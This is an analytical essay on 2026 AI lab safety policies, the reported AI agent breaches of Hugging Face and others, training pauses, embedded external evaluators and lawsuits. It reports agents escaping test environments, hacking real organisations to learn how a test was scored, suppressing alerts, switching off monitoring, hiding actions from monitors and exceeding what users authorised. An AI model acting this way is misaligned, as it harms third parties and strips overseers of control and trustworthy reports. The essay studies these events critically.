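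Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in the four and a half months to 8 July 2026, the date of version 3.4. Most of the changes were small, and some were improvements. But Anthropic plans an outside review of its compliance only about once a year, and the reviewer will first have to work out which rules applied when.

### OpenAI's framework, its competitor clause and its safety team

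In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. OpenAI could now release a model rated High once it judged the safeguards sufficient. The company also stopped tracking AI persuasion under the framework, because it didn't think persuasion could cause severe enough harm, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. Some safety experts praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that evade safeguards, while others objected to the changes.

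The most disputed addition allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly admit that it is making the adjustment, and ensure that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

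This is stricter than it first looks, and the public admission makes it fairly easy to check. But the least careful developer can still set the standard for everyone else. If several companies adopt the same clause, each can lower its safeguards to just above those of the worst company and truthfully claim to be safer. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, which made critics less willing to trust OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

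The rule for Critical models had its first real test in 2026. OpenAI had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached the Critical level, the company said it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for hacking, and linked to the April 2025 framework. It began releasing Astra two days after that.

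OpenAI's own rule required it to "halt further development". It paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued other work on Astra. The company can answer that the halt was only meant to last until it had specified strong enough safeguards, and that it had done so by September. That is a fair reading of the text, but it means that OpenAI itself decided what a Critical safeguard was, and whether it had one, in the few weeks before a major launch.

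The test did show that the threshold affected OpenAI's behaviour. The company said publicly that its own model had reached the most dangerous level, when saying nothing would have been easier, and accepted some delay as a result. This counts as tested performance, though modest.

The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because nobody disputes that responsibility for biological and cyber risks now lies with senior staff in separate teams. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The former head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro,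 now works on AI that improves itself.

Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, stress that news of the reported break-up came just after OpenAI admitted it could no longer rule out Critical hacking abilities in one of its models. They also recall the Superalignment team, which OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years, but dissolved the team in less than a year without keeping the promise.

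There is a reasonable case for the reorganisation. Warnings sent to a central safety team can be filed and forgotten, and specialists who sit with the engineers may have more influence. The Safety Advisory Group, which the framework puts in charge, still exists, and OpenAI slowed Astra down in August, after the reported break-up. If the reorganisation has a downside, I expect it to appear in risks that cross several specialisms, since no single team is now responsible for assessing them together.

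### Telling learning from backsliding

Companies that loosen a rule nearly always say they have learned something, and sometimes this is true. In October 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay did no harm. The company then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had made its staff rush.

The timing of a revision can help show whether a company is backsliding. A rule that doesn't yet apply doesn't restrict the company, so a backsliding company has little reason to loosen it until it is about to apply.

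| Revision | What the company loosened | How close the old rule was to binding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may fall if a competitor's are weaker | OpenAI expected models that could create a risk of severe harm "soon" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Its next security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Eight days before the first model under that standard |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A higher threshold for AI research ability, and no pledge to pause | Two weeks after Anthropic called the old threshold hard to rule out |

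In May 2025 Anthropic edited a footnote, a change it called minor. Until then the company had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

The timing in February 2026 looks worse. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old threshold for AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Fourteen days later, Anthropic made the threshold much higher and replaced the obligation with a recommendation to the industry. In Anthropic's defence, it had just published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covers much of the same material. The pledge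 to pause was further from taking effect, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and others didn't, had "not yet arisen".

All three revisions fail the timing check, but this is weaker evidence of backsliding than it seems, because companies also learn most about a rule when they are about to apply it and have to work out what compliance involves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of honest revisions and 90 per cent of self-serving ones come shortly before a rule binds. Bad timing is then only 1.5 times as likely in a self-serving revision as in an honest one. For three independent revisions the ratio would be about 3.4, but these aren't independent, because both companies faced the same competition.

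A revision is easier to judge alongside what the company tightened at the same time and how burdensome that was. Anthropic's Risk Reports take work, but they are far less of a burden than a pause would be. OpenAI's practices in the autumn of 2026 are better evidence of learning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI tightened these practices when they were most burdensome, which is the opposite of what backsliding predicts, although it had just had a very public failure. Less reassuringly, the November post says that OpenAI's decisions "may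 be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework required the group to assess the safeguards of every model that crossed a threshold. That may only be loose wording in a blog post, and the rewritten framework should make the group's role clear.

The history of the exception in Anthropic's policy also affects how far the dropped pledge should lower an adequacy estimate. In the earlier worked example, such an event had a probability of 0.6 in an ineffective society and 0.2 in an adequate one. But the pledge had been conditional from the start, and informed observers already doubted that Anthropic would honour it. If the probability in an adequate society is nearer 0.4, the adequacy estimate falls from 21 to 15 per cent instead of to 8. Anyone who took the original pledge at face value in 2023 gave Anthropic too much credit then and has more to correct now.

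### When companies say that promises are not enough

OpenAI now makes an argument much like Anthropic's. Around the start of December 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They argued that common standards would stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

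If the two companies are right, voluntary commitments by single developers can't make the response to AI adequate, however sincere they are. The argument is also convenient, since it excuses a company from acting alone. It would be more credible if the company supported specific binding rules that would burden it. Anthropic has moved towards supporting such rules since Williams and Freund criticised it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Amodei presented ideas for legislation on the pace of frontier development hours before OpenAI published its proposal.

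OpenAI did not say who would enforce its limits or what governments would do. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders would find a threshold based partly on perplexity harder to check than the Seoul promise to publish a document by a certain date.

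## Reading the response to the AI agent breaches of 2026

Muehlhauser's 2013 case for hope depended partly on decision-makers acting once they saw warning signs. Testing that premise properly required an incident serious enough to alarm people who didn't already follow AI. The first such incident came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company without anyone telling them to. Other developers soon admitted that their agents had done similar things. The response over the next five months is the best evidence so far on whether visible warning signs lead to safety measures.

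### The breaches and the signs before them

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI says the agents got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and that most of the activity came from a research model it used only internally. The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Dubach's timeline, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. About 700 agents took part.

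Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents attacked a real company to do better on a test.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and in September it added a fourth case. Meta and Google later disclosed breaches too. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

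There had been earlier warning signs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information, concluded that the companies' internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". According to the contents page of OpenAI's incident report, agents used an internal system in May to communicate with each other in ways OpenAI hadn't expected, and in early July they compromised that system and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warnings or failed to act on them.

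The 2013 premise needs a qualification. Signals visible only to specialists and OpenAI's staff had little effect, and the company changed course only after a breach it had to explain publicly. A society that responds this way will respond too late if the first dangerous failure is also the first public one.

### How long each step took

Before an incident can change anything, somebody has to discover it, tell the people affected, and then act. The table gives the dates for three incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

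| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare data | Escape during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July | 18 June | 20 September |
| Discovery | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Probably during OpenAI's review after July | 20 September |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Australian government told on 10 September | By 25 September |
| Event to disclosure by OpenAI | 10 days | 84 days | About 5 days |
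| Main action | Training pause, announced on 18 August | Australian inquiry | Wider pause, from 20 September |

Hugging Face found the July attack at least a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI announced a training pause 28 days after admitting its agents were responsible, though it had restricted some risky work sooner.

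The Medicare case is the most worrying of the three. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents got into non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents could do this sort of thing after the first 33 of the 84 days, and it was reviewing their past activity for the other 51.

How bad the 51 days look depends on when OpenAI found the Medicare access. If it found the access in July, it waited weeks to tell the government concerned. If it found the access in September, it disclosed promptly but searched slowly. A legal reporting deadline, such as California's 15 days, would speed up a company that delays disclosure but not one that is still searching.

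OpenAI seems to have learned by September, when it reacted much faster to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, probably an error for 20 September, the date in OpenAI's report.) By then the company had new rules for its most capable models. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and it expected staff to stop the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes.

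Three incidents are too few to extrapolate from, though, especially as we only know the lags for the ones somebody found. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If agents get better at this, the most serious incidents could take the longest to discover.

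### What the companies gave up

No law made any company stop work after July. Several did so anyway.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August |
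| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, reported on 28 September |

The August pause applied only to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs to study how its models behaved. The pause was narrower than the headlines suggested, but the company said the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The September pause was shorter but covered far more.

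In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, yet it later decided to switch off some training environments for a few weeks. Dropping the pledge therefore did not mean that the company would never stop anything. But the old pledge was about halting a frontier model while competitors carried on, and switching off some training environments for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in the table. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company withheld the model after internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. A developer's own testing stopped this release, which no safety institute is publicly known to have achieved. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Christiano was counting on this incentive in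 2013, but it works best for faults that customers would notice. It gives a company less reason to fix a model that behaves well for customers and badly when it detects no oversight.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slowing down could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if it allowed "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The essay proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its rivals did.

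Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The rivals who agreed with Amodei made no comparable commitment to a slower pace. Slowing down is the step that would set them back most, and none of them can safely take it alone.

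AI company employees also issued a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter is an announcement, and how much we can learn from it depends on where the signatories work. An employee risks little by signing if their chief executive has just said the same thing, but more if the chief executive disagrees.

Some employees took bigger risks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, and later pledged to give away his equity. Wiblin thinks Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly while working with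 outsiders. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they may discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators.

### Inquiries and a lawsuit

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, although people often list the investigation among the attack's consequences. If Axios is right, the investigation is evidence that the FTC was already paying attention, not that the breach made it act.

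Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. METR says its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony at the end of that month on the attack and similar incidents across the industry. Australia began its own inquiry, and the EU sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Legislators can hold inquiries with little effort and obtain information that nobody would otherwise publish. Wiblin wants the new Congress to question company staff under oath. Among other things, he would ask for the full story of how a swarm of agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, and ask whether companies have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish.

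California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company admitted responsibility. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. He blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Bonta was also looking at Anthropic in September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

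The fines Bonta wants are small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, 80 violations would come to $400,000. A court might count far more violations, but the other remedies are a bigger threat to a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a similar order under a law written for frontier models. Without it, he has to persuade a court that much more general laws apply.

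The lawsuit takes substantial resources, but it isn't very surprising. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, so an attorney general in an ineffective society might well have sued too. A court order that forced OpenAI to contain its models better during testing would be much stronger evidence of an effective society.

### Resumed training and new releases

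During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open how many harder ways there were.

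The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that by then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model is at the Critical level for hacking. It is also the first model OpenAI has released publicly at the High level for speeding up AI research, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded by expanding monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests.

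OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. Since September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed GPT-6 Astra on an overall index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). On that index, Fable 5.2 now scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises prices a fifth lower and says that the new Astra beats Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5 per cent of the cost.

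Anthropic didn't visibly slow its releases either. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 by mid-November. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together, and Anthropic had promised only the evaluators, so this isn't quite hypocrisy. Still, a reader who took the essay's title literally would have expected fewer launches.

On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised $81.3 billion and was worth about $2 trillion at the opening price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message from that day in which Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to "bend to either business or political pressure".

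He argued that the money strengthens the company's resolve, and it does make a delay easier to survive. But Anthropic has also committed itself to nearly $900 billion of computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so the commitments equal about eleven years of sales at that rate. The company can only meet them if it keeps growing fast. A long pause would therefore cost Anthropic far more now than in August, and we would learn more about the company if it happened.

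### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise to embed evaluators is the easiest to check of those the companies made in September. These outside researchers would work in a developer's offices with roughly the same access as its own staff, so that they could see problems the developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose.

A pilot at OpenAI showed why this is worth doing. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page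 report, and the public got a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to say if it did.

This pilot began seven weeks before Altman's promise, and METR had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic by March, so the practice was spreading before the breaches became public. In September the companies added a promise of continuing access at the level of an employee.

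OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted, among other things, time to fix problems before the assessors made them public. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can talk to freely |
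| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the best terms, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will publish two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential details but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has only six weeks, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027.

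This all falls short of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that nobody gets to read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Zvi adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three researchers OpenAI fired also think the company has retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

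OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has some reason to be cautious, because evaluators who move between rival companies could leak secrets, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, though it believes no sensitive information was lost. But fear of leaks doesn't explain why the assessments don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own rules.

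Limited access affects what evaluators can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) The team had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

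OpenAI announced the four agreements one day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, too late for the new assessments to affect that release.

### Two ways to read the response

An optimist can point out that companies in a fierce race gave up time and money when no law required it. Few pessimists had predicted this. James Miller's theory of a race, for example, made it seem unlikely that a leading developer would stop while its rivals went on. Schubert was also right to expect, contrary to Hobbhahn, that people would not quickly forget a serious AI incident. AP reports that in December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, so interest had not faded after five months.

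A pessimist can reply that the pauses were short, that the companies themselves decided when to end them, and that competition soon drove their decisions again. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, whereas Amodei had asked for a year or two. Some of that time was spent on repairs, which a company might make without putting safety before sales, just as a shop might close to fix its locks after a burglary. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's duties to its nonprofit parent, lists how quickly to resume training among the decisions that OpenAI's staff made themselves after only partial repairs.

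Several of the later facts fit one account better than the other. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra favours the optimist, because it followed a bad test result rather than a break-in and so is hard to explain as repair work. The quick reaction on 20 September also favours the optimist. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra favours the pessimist, since a company serious about pacing would be slow to release a model that can speed up AI research. The terms for the evaluators also favour the pessimist, because they fell short of a specific promise within ten weeks, while people were still paying attention.

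Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading developers would pause after such a breach 70 per cent of the time in an adequate society and 40 per cent of the time in an ineffective one. Suppose also that, after pausing, they would resume work and release a stronger model without outside confirmation of their repairs 30 per cent of the time in an adequate society and 70 per cent in an ineffective one. The pause alone is 1.75 times as likely in an adequate society as in an ineffective one, but the pause and the release together are only 0.75 times as likely, which is slight evidence of ineffectiveness. If an adequate society would instead allow such a release half the time, because the repairs were good, the combined ratio is 1.25, which is slight evidence of adequacy.

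Whether the response should raise or lower confidence in civilisational adequacy depends mostly on whether the repairs worked and whether GPT-6.2 Astra respects its limits better than the model OpenAI withheld. If Astra does, the seven-week pause in training may have been long enough. Apollo's four-month review should end around March 2027. Apollo is checking several claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. If it finds that they have, and that OpenAI's monitors missed it, OpenAI resumed training too early.

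## Judging how researchers revised their estimates

Researchers have treated these events as evidence since 2023, and several have changed their minds in public. We can check their revisions as we check the events, by asking which hypothesis an event should have made more or less likely, whether the researcher changed their estimate by a sensible amount, and whether they also counted later events that pointed the other way.

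### Barnett's case for expecting sensible rules

Barnett published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. He argued against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the idea that people will be "asleep at the wheel" and put no substantial safety rules on AI unless the small community worried about extinction rescues them. He found this assumption, usually unstated, in many stories about AI catastrophe. Schubert had named the general habit "sleepwalk bias" in 2016.

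Barnett was impressed that governments had acted in 2023 although AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. He expected their rules to be sensible for three reasons: people think ahead and often take the advice of well-informed experts; AI will improve noticeably over years, which leaves time to study each model and demonstrate how it fails; and people naturally care about AI not killing everyone.

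Barnett then applied his view to a hard case, "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Habryka had told him that he still didn't expect governments to adopt any tests that would reliably catch it. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, rising to 75 to 94 per cent if AI had transformed the world by then. Developers might have to run a model in a simulated world, alter its weights to get it "drunk" before questioning it, or use a second model as a lie detector. He didn't claim that these methods would catch all deception.

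He advised worrying less about whether regulation would happen and more about whether it would be any good. He was particularly sceptical of general campaigning to raise public alarm.

The events of 2023 justified lowering the probability of "inattentive", as the essay does. They did little to support its shift of much of that probability to "adequate", because an ineffective society would have held the same summit and signed much the same order. The case for that shift therefore depends on Barnett's three reasons alone.

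### What his critics objected to

Most people who replied accepted the first step. A commenter called JWS agreed strongly and blamed the old assumption on the politics of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the people who worry about AI are libertarians who expect little from any government.

One critic was less impressed by the events themselves, calling the Bletchley declaration "super vague" and saying that control of AI was "just barely" in it. Another reported an attendee's remark that the summit had hardly discussed agents, perhaps because the agents of 2023 were too mediocre for anyone to imagine better ones. This was a minor complaint at the time, but less than three years later agents broke into Hugging Face. The summit's neglect of agents now looks like decent evidence against Barnett's claim that people think ahead.

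Several commenters objected that people worried about extinction had worked hard to bring the response about. One suggested looking at governments that those people had hardly influenced, which is a good test. China drew up rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Its 2023 rules on generative AI made developers evaluate their training data and test what their models produce. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021. Governments evidently do regulate AI without prompting from people who fear extinction.

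But China's testing standard did not focus on catastrophic risks, and the EU's original proposal had no real rules for general-purpose models. The same commenter thought that concern about extinction had shaped key parts of Biden's order, which would otherwise have looked more like the White House's earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. So Barnett was right that regulation happens by default but, as his critics argued, regulation of catastrophic risk required advocacy. Regulation of that kind is what matters for p(doom), and it was easy to undo in Washington.

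In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue from around the same time, Habryka and OliviaJ disagreed about whether people could have pushed harder before 2023. Habryka said that people working on AI policy had spent about five years urging colleagues not to mention extinction in public. In his account, others stopped listening after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX discredited the movement's leaders, and their open letters and articles moved policy. He thought they could have done this at least a year earlier. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, doubted that anyone could have spoken so openly before ChatGPT without a backlash. She had heard of a congressional office that took somebody less seriously for raising the subject.

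Habryka admitted that he had a rival explanation, in which everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4. But if his first explanation is right, governments' silence before 2023 is weaker evidence of inattention than it seemed, because the people who knew most about the danger were deliberately keeping quiet.

The last objection is about the difficulty of alignment. One critic found the new policies only slightly encouraging because nobody understands AI systems as well as engineers normally understand a dangerous machine. He thought little short of a complete halt would make him feel much safer until somebody does. He guessed that most of the disagreement about society's competence was a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Barnett had said something similar about his disagreement with people who want a pause.

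I think this guess is correct, and it makes adequacy estimates hard to compare. Two people can agree about every summit and every law and still give very different estimates, because one of them thinks a modest response is enough. Barnett's later views fit the pattern. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. One argument that persuaded him, according to *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people could correct a model slightly cleverer than themselves and then use it to help align the next one. Anyone who accepts this argument will judge governments more adequate than before, even if they have done nothing new.

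### How Barnett's forecast stands

Barnett's forecast runs to 2035. A matching question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, stood at 82 per cent in February 2026, as listed on the page for *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* That is within his range, although few people will bet carefully on something nine years away.

The passing of time should have lowered the forecast a little. About 28 per cent of the period has gone by with no federal rule of this kind. If such a rule was equally likely to arrive in any month, the middle of Barnett's range should have fallen from 75 per cent to about 63 per cent. He expected rules to tighten as AI grew more powerful, so he probably thought a rule was more likely in the later years, and the fall should be smaller.

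The forecast could also come true without making anyone much safer. One critic bet on "yes" but still expected catching and fixing deceptive alignment to remain mostly unsolved in 2035. A law might, for example, require lie detectors that don't work. The forecast therefore tests attention and will, but gives little evidence about technical quality, which is what Habryka doubted.

While defending the essay, Barnett said the policies of 2023 came from a world in which AI still had a tiny impact, and that he expected them to become much stricter as AI became a larger part of people's lives. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so his prediction is easier to test. The EU has gained enforceable powers and three American states have passed laws, as he expected. But Trump revoked Biden's order, which contained the one broad set of binding federal duties, and Congress has not replaced it. Stimson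 Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted soon afterwards that Trump was likely to restore some of the order. He did bring back government testing of new models, but mostly through voluntary agreements.

Biden's order was the first piece of evidence Barnett mentioned, and it was revoked less than fifteen months after his essay. Anyone who raised their adequacy estimate because of the order should have lowered it again in January 2025, and those who had called the order a turning point should have lowered theirs the most. The estimates didn't need to fall all the way back, because executive orders are easy to revoke and researchers should have allowed for that in 2023.

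Barnett's advice about campaigning has held up less well than his prediction of more regulation. Charbel Raphael, who co-founded the training programme ML4Good, takes nearly the opposite position. *Best practices already exist... the priority bottleneck is not finding more best practices* argues that political will is missing, that computer scientists who want to do good should move into advocacy, and that arguing about perfect safeguards is a luxury while "we're this far from the floor". The American record supports him, because Congress had several serious drafts in 2026 and passed none. The European record is more favourable to Barnett, because the EU passed a law and much of the trouble is now over details, such as whether it covers models under test.

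### Pessimists who gave ground

An exchange in the comments under *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* shows how differently people can revise their views after the same surprise. One commenter wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT, and that he and others had told them so beforehand. He thought this mistake should lead them to consider whether they also trusted their own models too much, were too confident that AI would take off suddenly, or had too high a p(doom).

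Another commenter conceded part of this. He had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mainly because he knew of no policy that seemed likely to help. He now thought "the basic idea" of Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay was false, because recent developments had alarmed a good number of people and changed the situation. He also resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less where no clear model supported it. But he still thought it likely that governments would do something catastrophically counter-productive within a few years.

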